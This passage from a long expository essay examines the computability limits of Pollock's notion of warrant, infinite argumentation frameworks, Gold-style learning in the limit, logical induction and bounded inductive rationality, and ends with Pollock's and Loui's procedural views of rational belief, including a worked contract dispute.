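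The reasons themselves need restricting because some of them raise questions that no trial-and-error procedure can answer. Suppose an agent has a defeasible reason to believe, of any program that prints numbers, that it will print forever. One such program searches for twin primes (primes that differ by 2, like 11 and 13) and prints each pair it finds, and nobody knows whether it would print forever. For each n, the agent also has a defeasible reason to believe that the program will print no more than n items, which defeats the belief that it will print forever. This second belief is itself defeated if the agent works out that the program prints item n + 1. "This program will print forever" is then warranted exactly when it is true.

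No trial-and-error procedure correctly settles, for every program, whether it will print forever. Given any such procedure, you can write a program P that runs the procedure on P itself, since there are standard ways to give a program access to its own text. P prints another number whenever the procedure's current answer is that P will stop, and prints nothing whenever the answer is that P will print forever. If the procedure settles on "stop", P prints forever, and if it settles on "forever", P stops printing, so either answer is wrong. If the procedure never settles, it also fails. No reasoner can therefore be i.d.e.-adequate for an agent with these reasons, however well it builds arguments.

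Each belief in this example has infinitely many possible defeaters, but an endless chain of defeaters causes the same problem even if no argument has more than one. Suppose the first entry in a log makes some claim, and each time a program prints a number, the log gains two more entries, each discrediting the entry before it. If the program stops, the log has an odd number of entries and nothing discredits the last one, so the claim in the first entry is warranted. If the program prints forever, the log never ends and the claim is not warranted. A procedure that could decide whether the claim is warranted could therefore also decide whether the program prints forever.

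Any correct version of Pollock's theorem has to exclude both cases. One sufficient restriction is that only finitely many arguments bear on each question, counting defeaters, their defeaters and so on. An agent that eventually builds every argument would then have all the relevant ones by some stage, and its answer could not change after that. This is stricter than necessary, since a theorem has infinitely many proofs and the first one the agent finds settles the matter. But some such restriction is needed, and Pollock's later statement that the warranted conclusions form a Δ2 set holds only for agents whose reasons meet it.

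### Infinite argumentation frameworks

Recent work on Dung's abstract frameworks of arguments and attacks shows how hard the unrestricted problem is. Andrews and San Mauro (2025) note in *On the Complexity of the Grounded Semantics for Infinite Argumentation Frameworks* that systems that build arguments from rules can generate infinitely many arguments from finitely many rules, so infinite frameworks arise naturally.

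In some argumentation frameworks, a program can determine, for any two arguments, whether one attacks the other. The grounded extension, the counterpart of Pollock's 1987 rules, is calculated in rounds, each of which accepts whatever the arguments accepted so far can defend. If there are finitely many arguments, this takes at most as many rounds as there are arguments. If there are infinitely many, even infinitely many rounds may not be enough. Suppose argument C has attackers D1, D2, D3 and so on, and the arguments accepted by round n counter-attack the first n of them but no others. After any finite number of rounds, some of C's attackers are still unanswered, so C can be accepted only in a further round that comes after all the finite ones.

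Mathematicians number the rounds of the defence step with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. Andrews and San Mauro prove that the rounds can continue as far as the first ordinal that no program can describe, but never further. They also prove that membership in the grounded extension is "Π¹₁-complete". An argument belongs to the grounded extension if it is in every set of arguments that the defence step leaves unchanged, so the definition refers to all sets of arguments, whereas a Δ2 definition refers only to individual numbers. "Complete" means that every question of this logical form can be translated into a question about membership. There is even a single fixed framework for which trial and error is far too weak to decide membership. *Complexity in finitary argumentation (extended version)* (Andrews and San Mauro, 2025) concludes that in the general infinite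 case no computation gives useful evidence, at any finite time, for or against accepting an argument.

The result rules out a general guarantee that thinking longer brings an agent closer to what is warranted, but it concerns worst cases. The hard framework encodes an enormous collection of mathematical problems, and the reasons an ordinary robot uses may not produce anything like it.

In finitary frameworks, where each argument has only finitely many attackers, the numbered finite rounds are always enough to find the grounded extension. If a program can also print the complete list of any argument's attackers, the accepted arguments are recursively enumerable, as Xu and Luo (2026) explain in *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks*. A program can list them by running the rounds and printing each argument as it is accepted.

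This is consistent with the proof that no program can list the warranted conclusions, because an agent that does first-order logic can't print complete lists of attackers. To do so, it would have to know whether a proof of F exists. Andrews and San Mauro give an example with the same structure. In their framework, argument n attacks argument m exactly when program number m, given its own number as input, halts at step n. Each argument has at most one attacker, and a program can check whether one given argument attacks another. But no program can determine in general whether an argument has an attacker, because that would solve the halting problem. Whether the warranted conclusions can be listed depends on whether the agent can know that it has seen all the defeaters.

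Less is settled about Pollock's later rules, which use status assignments and correspond to Dung's preferred semantics. Under these rules, an argument is undefeated if it belongs to every preferred extension. A set of arguments is admissible if its members don't attack one another and it defends them all, and a preferred extension is an admissible set that isn't contained in a larger one. Xu and Luo place the problem of deciding whether an argument is undefeated in Π¹₁, even when a program can list every argument's attackers, but this is only an upper bound.

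The bound is much lower when each argument has finitely many attackers and a program can list them all. An argument is in every preferred extension exactly when every admissible set can be extended to an admissible set that contains it. In this case, testing whether a set is admissible takes infinitely many checks, each on finitely many arguments. A standard compactness argument then reduces the whole condition to the form "for every n there is an m such that", followed by something a program can check. Whether a program prints forever is a question of the same form, because a program prints forever if, for every n, there is a step m by which it has printed n items. So trial and error may still fail under Pollock's later rules, even for an agent that can list all the defeaters of every argument, but the problem is far easier than the general infinite case.

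## Limit standards in learning theory and logical uncertainty

Pollock's notion of warrant is one of several standards that judge a reasoner by the answers it eventually reaches. Learning theorists developed such a standard for inquirers who wait for data, and more recent work extends it to degrees of belief in mathematical claims. The recent version is more ambitious because it also constrains what a reasoner believes before the relevant proofs are found.

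### Identification in the limit

Besides studying trial-and-error computation, Gold defined what it means to learn a language from examples. Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, dates the definition to 1964. A language here is a set of strings. The learner receives one string at a time, forever, and after each one it guesses which language the strings come from. It identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, it always makes the same correct guess. To solve a learning problem, it must do this for every language the problem allows, whatever order the strings arrive in.

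*Formal Learning Theory Kernel* describes two standard ways of presenting the data. A text lists only strings that belong to the language. Strings can repeat, but each one in the language must eventually appear. An informant also includes the strings outside the language and labels every string by whether it belongs.

A simple example uses numbers in place of strings. Suppose a machine prints every whole number from 1 up to some ceiling, in any order and with repetitions, and you have to work out the ceiling. One method is to guess the highest number printed so far. If the ceiling is 7, this guess is right once the first 7 appears, and it never changes again. This method works for every ceiling, so the problem is solvable in the limit, although you can never be sure that no higher number will appear.

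No method can solve this problem if we also allow the possibility that there is no ceiling and the machine prints every whole number. Suppose one could. We could show it 1s until it guesses that the ceiling is 1, which it must eventually do because a machine with that ceiling prints only 1s. We could then show it 2s until it guesses 2, 3s until it guesses 3, and so on, and it must eventually make each guess for the same reason. This sequence contains every whole number, so the right answer is that there is no ceiling, but the method never stops changing its guess.

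This argument doesn't depend on how fast the method runs, or even on whether a computer could carry it out, so more computing power wouldn't help, but better data would. If an informant goes through the numbers in order and says whether the machine prints each one, you can guess "no ceiling" until you reach a number the machine never prints, then switch to the number before it, so you change your guess at most once.

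### Convergence as a justification

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes formal learning theory as a "normative epistemology" and names Hilary Putnam, Clark Glymour and Kevin Kelly among the philosophers who developed it. Kelly argues that a method of inquiry is justified by a guarantee that it will converge to the right answer to the question asked. The guarantee must hold in every situation compatible with the inquirer's assumptions, however unlikely that situation may seem.

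Justification of this kind depends on the question and the assumptions. You are justified in guessing the highest number so far if you are entitled to assume that there is a ceiling, but without that assumption the same method has no such guarantee, even though you may have seen the same numbers. Kelly's approach therefore differs from theories that try to measure how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis.

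When no method can solve a problem, it makes little sense to blame an inquirer for failing, but a method may still offer a weaker guarantee. Suppose you only want to know whether the machine has a ceiling, and after each number you answer "no" if it is a new record and "yes" otherwise. If there is a ceiling, the records stop and your answers settle on "yes". If there isn't, "no" keeps recurring, though your answers may never settle on it. Kelly would call the hypothesis that there is a ceiling verifiable in the limit but not decidable in the limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Basic Formal Definitions* sets out the theory's formal notions, mostly following his 1996 treatment.

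None of these guarantees specifies how many examples you need. Shafer explains that the limitations of Gold's definition help motivate a later one, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in the 1980s. It requires a learner to be probably almost right after a number of examples that you can calculate in advance. Suppose the machine draws each number independently from a fixed distribution. After 300 draws, you can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of future numbers will exceed the highest so far, because 0.99^300 is just under 0.05. This holds even if there is no ceiling. This guarantee sets a deadline, but it requires an assumption about how the machine picks its numbers and applies to an easier problem.

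Critics object that convergence does not determine what to believe now, and Kelly has replied to them. The theory of logical induction is an attempt to specify more about the beliefs a reasoner holds before they converge.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

Gold's learner is uncertain because it needs more data, but an agent can also be uncertain about things that follow from what it already knows. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) imagine a computer whose program you know. You might be unsure of its output because you can't see its input, or because it is working out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and you haven't had time to do the calculation yourself. In the second case, you could resolve the uncertainty by thinking, without observing anything new.

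Standard probability theory doesn't allow the second kind of uncertainty. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is even, its evenness follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so every sentence implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". An agent that obeys the law must therefore be as sure that the digit is even as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. It would have to be logically omniscient, meaning that it knows everything that follows from what it knows. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) likewise points out that bounded agents' probability estimates can't be expected to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation.

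In logical uncertainty, a standard that applies only in the limit is easy to satisfy. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that gives every sentence probability 0, searches through all possible proofs, and raises a sentence's probability to 1 when it finds a proof. Every theorem eventually gets probability 1, but only once the reasoner has proved it, when a probability is no longer needed. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a reasoner that assigns sensible probabilities well before then.

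### Prices, traders and exploitation

"Logical Induction" starts with a deductive process, a program that adds finitely many theorems to a list each day. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. Each day the reasoner also gives every sentence a price between $0 and $1. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents means the reasoner believes the sentence to degree 0.75 and will buy or sell shares at that price.

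A trader is a betting strategy. Each day it places an order to buy or sell shares, and the order can depend on all prices so far, including that day's. Traders must be efficiently computable, meaning the time they take to produce the order for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a compact statement of the theory, notes that this particular time limit isn't crucial.

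Orders must also vary continuously with prices, so that a tiny change in price makes only a tiny change in the order. This is because the reasoner has to price sentences about its own prices, such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy. Otherwise, it is false and they should sell. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there would be no price at which it did neither. If its orders change continuously from buying to selling, such a price exists.

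Before anyone knows which sentences are true, a trader has a separate net worth for each way of labelling the sentences true or false that the theorems listed so far don't rule out by simple propositional logic. A trader exploits the market if, across all days and all these labellings, its net worth never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process lists the sentence on day 10. After nine days, the trader has spent $4.50 and would lose it all if the sentence were false. On day 10 it holds ten shares, which cost $5 and are now certainly worth $10. It gains another 50 cents each day after that, so after 100 days it is $50 ahead. The trader exploits the market because it never risks more than $4.50 and its gains have no limit.

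A trader can also profit without finding out which sentences are true. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a case where the axioms prove that at least one of two sentences is true but can't prove either one individually. A trader buys 10 shares in the first sentence at 20 cents each and 10 in the second at 30 cents each, spending $5.

| Which sentences are true | Value of the shares | Trader's net worth |
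|---|---|---|
| both | $20 | $15 |
| only the first | $10 | $5 |
| only the second | $10 | $5 |
| neither | $0 | −$5 |

Once the deductive process has listed the theorem that at least one is true, the last row drops out and the trader is at least $5 ahead. If the prices stayed the same, it could repeat the trade every day. The trader profits because the two prices add up to 50 cents when they should add up to at least $1.

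The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A reasoner whose prices satisfy it is a logical inductor. The criterion relaxes the requirement in a traditional argument for the laws of probability, that a rational agent should never be open to a "Dutch book", a set of bets on which it is bound to lose. Only a logically omniscient agent could avoid every Dutch book, since a bookmaker needs to know just one logical fact that the agent doesn't. A logical inductor can lose money to such a bookmaker, but no efficiently computable trader can win unlimited amounts from it at limited risk.

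### What follows from the criterion

The first theorem is that every price converges. If the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and then rising above 60, a trader could buy one share each time it was low and sell it each time it was high. It would make at least 20 cents per cycle with no more than 40 cents at risk, so it would exploit the market. (The full proof smooths the trader's orders to make them continuous.)

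The second is that the prices are coherent in the limit, meaning the values they converge to obey the laws of probability. The prices of theorems go to $1, the prices of sentences that the axioms refute go to $0, and when two sentences can't both be true, the price of "one or the other" goes to the sum of their prices. If a theorem's price settled at 95 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a share every day for a guaranteed profit of about 5 cents each.

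The third theorem, provability induction, says that the reasoner can come to believe theorems before they are proved. If a program can efficiently write down a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n converges to $1, however hard the theorems are to prove. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists, and checking its output for input n takes 10^n days. The claim that its output for input 6 is 0, 1 or 2 will have no proof for a million days. The reasoner still learns the pattern, and from some day N on, it prices the nth claim close to $1 by day n. If it didn't, a trader could buy a share whenever the price was, say, below 95 cents, wait for the proof, make at least 5 cents and start again. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who in their telling learns to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved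 claims after verifying enough of them.

The reasoner also learns relations between sentences that it can't yet decide. In the same example, its prices for "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" eventually add up to about $1, even if it has no idea which is true. And if no efficient method predicts certain remote digits of π, it learns to price the claim that such a digit is 7 at about 10 cents. In the theory, learning all this "in a timely manner" means only that, for any margin of error, the prices stay within it after some day N, with no limit on how late N can be.

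Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties one might want in a reasoner of this kind, most of them from earlier literature. They designed their algorithm to have only two, being computable and being hard to exploit in practice, and they prove that versions of ten others follow. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something important about reasoning and isn't just a convenient definition.

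One of the five that remain is that a reasoner should become certain of a true generalisation as it checks more instances. On this point, logical induction and Pollock's standard can lead to different beliefs, even with unlimited time to reason. An agent with Pollock's defeasible rule settles on believing that a formula F has no proof whenever that is true, but a logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic doesn't always become certain of it. Peano arithmetic can't prove "F has no proof" in every case where it is true, because a program that lists the theorems of arithmetic would then also list the non-theorems of logic, which no program can do. The price of a sentence that the axioms can't prove always settles below $1, however many failed proofs of F the reasoner examines. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can be coherent in the limit and also become certain of every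 true generalisation of this kind.

Another theorem shows that a logical inductor remains a logical inductor if you change its prices on only finitely many days, for example by setting them all to zero on day 23. The criterion therefore requires little on any particular day.

### How the algorithm works and what it costs

Garrabrant and colleagues prove by construction that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. Their algorithm adds one more trader each day from a list of all efficiently computable traders. It limits how much each trader can lose, gives traders later in the list less weight, and sums their orders into one combined trader.

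It then looks for prices at which the combined trader can't gain much. Suppose there is one sentence, and at a price of p dollars the combined trader orders 10 × (0.7 − p) shares. The trader orders nothing at 70 cents, so the algorithm sets that price. If the trader would buy at any price, the algorithm sets the price at $1, where buying can't make a profit. With many sentences, the order for one may depend on the prices of the others, but because orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist.

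The algorithm approximates these prices by brute force. On day n, it tries lists of prices until it finds one at which the combined trader gains at most 2^−n dollars, whichever sentences are true. The combined trader's total gains are therefore at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1, so it can't exploit the market. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, because it includes a fixed fraction of that trader's orders. Therefore, no trader on the list can exploit the market.

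This method takes an enormous amount of computation. If the day's orders involve 40 sentences, checking a single list of prices means considering 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations of true and false. Garrabrant and colleagues don't give an overall running time, because it depends on details such as the order in which the algorithm lists the traders, but they call the runtime "abysmal". They intend the algorithm as a theoretical model, not for practical use. The algorithm also has no way to direct its computation toward the sentences that matter for a decision.

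Every logical inductor that reasons about a theory as strong as arithmetic has another limitation, which a faster algorithm wouldn't remove. No program can calculate, for every sentence and margin, a day after which the sentence's price must be within that margin of $1 if the sentence is provable. As with the search for a proof of F, a program that could do this could also decide which sentences are provable. *ARCHES* likewise observes that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for various tasks, and lists such estimates among the improvements that a theory of bounded rationality needs.

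### From beliefs to choices

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar idea to decisions. Their agent faces a sequence of decision problems, each with finitely many options. It picks one option and receives a reward between 0 and 1, but doesn't learn what reward the other options would have given.

An agent might have to choose between a bet that pays the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, and an option that pays 0.6 for certain. Under Bayesian decision theory, which assumes logical omniscience, the agent should work out the digit and take the bet if it is 1. Working out the digit is probably impossible in practice. If the agent can't predict it any better than a coin toss, it seems clear that the agent should take the 0.6.

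To get this result, the theory has the agent estimate the reward of each choice it makes and compare itself with a set of hypotheses, such as all the efficiently computable ones. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

1. In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it receives.
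2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have good grounds for rejecting it. The agent gets these by following the hypothesis's recommendation in some rounds and keeping a record, which is the sum of reward minus promise over those rounds. As the rejections continue, the record must fall without limit.

Suppose that in round t the agent can either bet on the 2^t-th binary digit of π or take a sure amount x, which it knows and which varies from round to round. If it can't predict the digits, its tests will turn out roughly as follows:

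| Recommendation | Promised reward | Average reward in tests | Record after 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| take the bet | 0.80 | about 0.50 | about −30 |
| take the bet | 0.45 | about 0.50 | about +5 |
| take the sure amount | x | x | 0 |

The agent can go on rejecting the first hypothesis, but it can reject the other two only finitely often. From some round on, its estimates must therefore be at least 0.45 and at least x. The same goes for hypotheses that promise 0.49, 0.499 and so on, so in the limit its estimates must be at least the larger of 0.5 and x. By the first condition, it must also earn that much on average. It can do so only by betting when x is below 0.5 and taking the sure amount when x is above 0.5, with exceptions that make up a vanishing share of rounds.

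The theory also gives sensible results when an option's reward depends on which option the agent will choose. Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.5, and option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this same problem and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know its choice in advance. If it knows that it will choose A, then B would give 1 and it should choose B. If it knows that it will choose B, then B would give 0 and it should choose A. Either way, choosing the best option contradicts what it knows, so no such agent can exist. A boundedly rational inductive agent avoids this contradiction. The hypothesis that recommends A and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always right, so the agent's average reward must be at least 0.5 in the limit, which means it chooses A in almost every round.

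Oesterheld and colleagues prove that computationally bounded agents can meet their criterion, and that agents who do so learn to value random lotteries at their average payoff. When two such agents play a game against each other, play can settle on any pattern, including coordinated ones, that gives each agent at least as much as it could secure for itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, these patterns include mutual cooperation, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

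The theory's agent aims for the highest reward in the present round, whatever that does to later ones. This is an important restriction because some real choices can't be undone, and an agent that tested a hypothesis by following a disastrous recommendation might not get another round. Oesterheld and colleagues also say that their agent needn't bet sensibly on π from the start. They say that no theory could tell an agent how to make the best use of, say, 10 hours of computing on any given problem, and that they have to settle for learning in the limit.

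### Ideal degrees of belief

The advantage of these theories over a standard that demands logical omniscience is that a program can satisfy them. They allow a reasonable agent to be unsure about a digit of π, and they can describe an agent that reasons about itself without contradiction. Logical induction still keeps the laws of probability, but applies them to the limits that prices converge to.

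Pollock observed that Bayesians also use a limit notion when they defend the laws of probability as describing only ideal degrees of belief, the ones an agent would have if it had worked out all the logical consequences of what it believes. If he is right, these Bayesians can't dismiss warrant merely because no real agent will ever finish its reasoning, since no real agent will reach the Bayesian ideal either.

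Logical induction makes Pollock's remark precise, because its prices converge to a coherent set of probabilities. It also shows why the ideal is a poor guide to betting. For any digit of π, the limiting price of "this digit is 7" is either $0 or $1. An agent that has to bet before it can compute the digit can't tell which, so a price of 10 cents is much more useful to it.

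## The case for judging the reasoning actually done

Pollock relied on a limit notion himself, but he didn't think it settles what anyone should believe today. In *Epistemology* he describes his topic as "real rationality as opposed to ideal rationality". People come to philosophy wondering what to believe and what to do, and he takes these to be questions about agents with limited memory and reasoning powers. When Bayesians reply that they are only interested in ideal agents, he answers that they have little to contribute to epistemology, because he wants to know how he himself should solve problems.

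Pollock's main argument, in *Rational Cognition*, is that it can't be true that an agent should do something it is unable to do. Philosophers often claim that a rational agent should believe every logical consequence of its beliefs. No real agent can work out all these consequences, so Pollock concludes that no correct rule for real agents requires it. He makes the same objection to a common reading of decision theory, on which an agent should consider every possible action and choose one with the highest expected utility. There are always infinitely many possible actions, so no agent can consider them all. The correct rules must require less, and one might be that an agent should revise its beliefs when it discovers a new consequence of them, which requires nothing until the agent makes the discovery.

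### Rules that can direct reasoning

For Pollock, procedural epistemology is the study of how to build a system that forms beliefs, including which inferences it should draw. He contrasts it with descriptive epistemology, the study of how to describe what the system is doing once it is running, which includes questions such as whether a justified true belief amounts to knowledge.

In *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition*, a chapter of the same book, he argues that procedural rules can refer only to the reasoner's internal states, because otherwise they couldn't direct its reasoning. Suppose a designer gives two robots the rule "if something looks red and your camera is in fact reliable, believe that it is red". The robots have identical images and memories, but one camera has drifted out of calibration. Under this rule, only the robot with the reliable camera should form the belief. No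 program could make both robots comply, because their internal states are the same. The designer could instead write a rule about whether the robot *believes* that its camera is reliable, since a program can read the robot's beliefs.

Pollock therefore rejects reliabilism as an account of how to reason. Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if the process behind it is in fact reliable, and he thinks it probably belongs to the analysis of knowledge instead. He also denies that the rules can refer only to beliefs. When you look around a room, you form beliefs about tables and people, but you rarely form beliefs about how things look to you. Your visual experience is an internal state too, so a rule can take you directly from the experience to a belief about the table.

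A rule telling the agent to believe exactly what is warranted would refer only to internal states, since what is warranted depends on the agent's own premises and reasons. But the rule couldn't direct reasoning, because no program can list the warranted propositions of an agent with a rich enough logic. Pollock similarly objects to theories on which a belief is justified if it coheres with everything else the agent believes, because checking each candidate belief against the whole set would take too much computation. He suggests that such theories might be true of warrant instead.

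### Knowing how to reason

An agent must be able to follow its rules of reasoning without first consulting them. Otherwise, it would need justified beliefs about what the rules were and whether they applied, and it would have to apply more rules to get those beliefs. Pollock compares the rules to a cyclist's knowledge of how to ride. A cyclist who leans too far can feel that something is wrong and correct it without being able to write down what cyclists should do.

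Pollock also compares a theory of rational belief to a grammar. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know how to do, from performance, what they actually do. People leave sentences unfinished and make grammatical mistakes, but they can usually recognise the mistakes when they think about them. A grammar describes their competence. Pollock holds that a theory of rational belief likewise describes people's competence in reasoning, and that philosophers' intuitions about whether an inference is rational come from the same ability to notice one's own mistakes.

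Pollock applies this to an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show red, black, a spade and a diamond. People have to choose which cards to turn over to check the hypothesis that every red card is a diamond. The answer is the red card and the spade, because a spade with a red side would refute the hypothesis. Most people choose the red card and the diamond. He thinks this is a failure of performance, since people see their mistake when someone explains it, which they couldn't do if they didn't know how to reason correctly.

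An artificial agent has no inborn competence to describe, so Pollock needs a different account of what makes its rules the right ones. He doesn't think such an agent should have to copy people. Evidence suggests, for example, that people have to learn to infer "not P" from "if P then Q" and "not Q", but a robot with that inference built in wouldn't be irrational. Pollock proposes a more general notion of rationality, on which an agent is rational if its design solves the same kind of problem that human reasoning solves. Such an agent forms beliefs about its surroundings, likes or dislikes what it finds, and acts to make its surroundings more to its liking.

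Designers can have many goals for such an agent, and Pollock mentions a kamikaze robot that isn't supposed to survive. But he argues that much the same abilities, including defeasible reasoning and long-range planning, help with a wide range of goals. He also says we should evaluate a design for forming beliefs by how much it helps the whole agent achieve its goal. This makes his standard less purely procedural than it first appears. Once the robot has its rules, we judge its beliefs by whether it followed them, but a designer choosing the rules has to consider how well robots with those rules would do.

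### Acting before the reasoning is finished

Pollock's claims about belief and action combine into an argument that an agent can reasonably act on a belief that more reasoning would overturn:

1. The main purpose of forming beliefs is to provide the information an agent needs in order to decide what to do.
2. A sophisticated reasoner never finishes reasoning, and it generally can't tell whether its present conclusions are final.
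3. If it acted only on conclusions that it knew to be final, it would hardly ever act, and its beliefs would be useless.
4. So it must be reasonable for the agent to act on the beliefs that are justified at the present stage.

OSCAR's design follows this pattern. Pollock's (1998) patent, *Architecture for an artificial agent that reasons defeasibly*, describes an agent that adopts and carries out plans based on its conclusions. The agent can retract both if further reasoning or new information supports something better.

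Sometimes an agent has no time to reason at all. Pollock points out that people don't calculate a trajectory to catch a baseball. They rely on what he calls "quick and inflexible" modules, which are fast because they build in assumptions, for example that nothing will get in the ball's way. He thinks a rational agent accepts their output unless it has an explicit reason not to, and that reasoning should overrule them when there is time.

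The argument shows that an agent can't always wait, but it doesn't follow that the agent should act as soon as it has a justified belief. Suppose a robot has to cut the red wire in a machine, and cutting any other wire would wreck the machine. One wire looks red, and the robot hasn't yet thought of anything that defeats this reason, so it is justified in believing that the wire is red. But it has ten minutes to spare and hasn't checked its memory for notes about the lighting, so cutting the wire now would be reckless.

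Pollock can explain this, because he holds that a sophisticated agent also reasons about its own reasoning. A student in an exam may decide to do the easy questions first. Mathematicians who know that long proofs often contain mistakes don't accept a complicated proof until someone has checked it. In the same way, the robot can be justified in believing that the wire is red and still have good reason to think longer before it cuts. Under a procedural standard, an agent can therefore be at fault for stopping too soon, even if each of its inferences was sound. Pollock leaves open how much control an agent should have over its thinking. He notes that scholars are often tempted to ignore possible problems with their theories, and an agent that could choose what to think about might do the same.

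Pollock keeps warrant as an "ideal target". He thinks theories that demand too much of real agents, such as the theory that they must believe every logical consequence of their beliefs, can be useful as descriptions of this target.

Pollock insists that theories of warrant "cannot stand alone". What is warranted depends on the rules for justified belief, and bad rules would produce their own set of warranted propositions, so he can't use warrant to show that the rules are good. In *Justification and Defeat*, he sets warrant aside and asks only which beliefs are justified given the agent's current inference graph.

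### Conclusions that get their standing from a procedure

On a stronger view, a sound procedure is what makes a conclusion rational, and there is no further target that the conclusion might miss. Ronald Loui, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, developed ideas that support this view. Loui (1992), in *Process and Policy*, proposes that we treat reasoning with limited resources as a kind of dispute. (He published a journal version in 1998.)

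Loui thinks that the success of mathematical logic has encouraged several misconceptions about reasoning. One is that rational belief is "constrained, not constructed". On this view, any combination of beliefs that logic and evidence don't rule out is acceptable, however someone arrived at it. Loui thinks instead that people construct rational beliefs by deliberating, so the process matters. He also rejects the ideas that all reasons are conclusive and that disputation is not essential to reasoning.

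He proposes treating rules that can conflict as policies, which are inputs to deliberation. A shop might have one rule that it refunds faulty goods and another that it gives no refunds after 30 days. These rules conflict when a customer brings back a faulty kettle on day 40. If they were meant as exact statements of what the shop should do in every case, somebody would have to find all such conflicts in advance and write the exceptions. When the rules are treated as policies, each supports one side of the argument, and the shop settles the conflict when it comes up.

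Loui argues that disputes suit an agent with limited resources that searches for arguments one at a time. Such an agent has to decide what to look for next. In a dispute, the side that is currently losing looks for a reply, so the agent spends its effort on arguments that could change the result. An agent that only collected arguments might use up its time finding more support for a claim that nobody contested.

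In his lecture slides *Formalizing Practical Argumentation*, Prakken (1998) describes Loui and Thomas Gordon's objection to nonmonotonic logics, which are formal systems for defeasible reasoning. Researchers designed these logics for agents with limited resources, yet the logics take a great deal of computation. According to Loui and Gordon, they deal with limited resources at the wrong level. A nonmonotonic logic defines which conclusions follow from all the available rules, and an agent with little time may be unable to work them out. A dispute protocol instead specifies what each side may do and when, and who has won. If the protocol also limits the number of turns, the agent can always finish.

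Prakken compares this with procedural justice, under which a decision is just if it is the outcome of a fair and effective procedure. Under procedural rationality, which he attributes to Loui, Gordon and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, a decision is rational if it is the outcome of such a procedure. Some people add that a dispute is a procedure of this kind.

The comparison can be taken in two ways, because fair procedures differ in whether their results can be wrong. John Rawls, whom Prakken lists among the theorists of procedural justice, contrasted criminal trials with gambling. The defendant in a trial either committed the crime or didn't, so even a fair trial can reach the wrong verdict. But if people freely make a series of fair bets, any resulting distribution of money is fair, and there is no independently correct distribution. The stronger view treats rational conclusions like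 the results of fair bets. This is plausible for the shop, since there may be no correct answer about the kettle until the shop has weighed its policies, but much less plausible for a question like whether a wire is red.

### A dispute with a limited number of turns

Suppose a company's purchasing program has to decide by the end of the day whether the company has a contract with a supplier. One part of the program generates arguments that there is a contract, and another generates arguments that there isn't. The dispute comes from Prakken's slides, except for the deadline and the last two turns.

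| Turn | Side | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For | Claims that there is a contract. |
| 2 | Against | Denies it. |
| 3 | For | The supplier made an offer and the company accepted it, which makes a contract. |
| 4 | Against | Concedes the offer, and that an offer and an acceptance make a contract. But the company replied late, and a late reply is not an acceptance. |
| 5 | For | Concedes that the reply was late. But the supplier recognised it, and a late reply that the supplier recognises is an acceptance. |
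| 6 | Against | Concedes that such a reply would be an acceptance, but denies that the supplier recognised it. |
| 7 | For | Produces an email in which the supplier confirms the order. |
| 8 | Against | Concedes that the supplier recognised the reply. |

In Prakken's version, a side wins if its arguments prevail and the other side has conceded every premise they rely on. After turn 6, the side arguing for a contract has an unanswered argument, but its opponent still denies one of the premises, so neither side has won. A program with a deadline needs a default for such cases. Suppose the protocol requires it to conclude that there is no contract unless the side arguing for one has won by the time the turns run out.

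With a budget of four turns, the program concludes that there is no contract, because nobody has answered the point about lateness. With six, it reaches the same conclusion, but now because one premise is still in dispute. With eight, it concludes that there is a contract.

If rationality requires only a fair and effective procedure, and six turns was a reasonable budget, then "no contract" was the rational conclusion after turn 6, not an estimate of what the program would have concluded with more time. Pollock could agree that the company acted reasonably, but he would add that the conclusion was not warranted if the email was already in the program's memory and nothing else there defeated it. Prakken lists as an open problem whether we should evaluate a dispute by the arguments the parties actually advanced, which is a procedural standard, or by all logically possible arguments, which is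 much closer to warrant.

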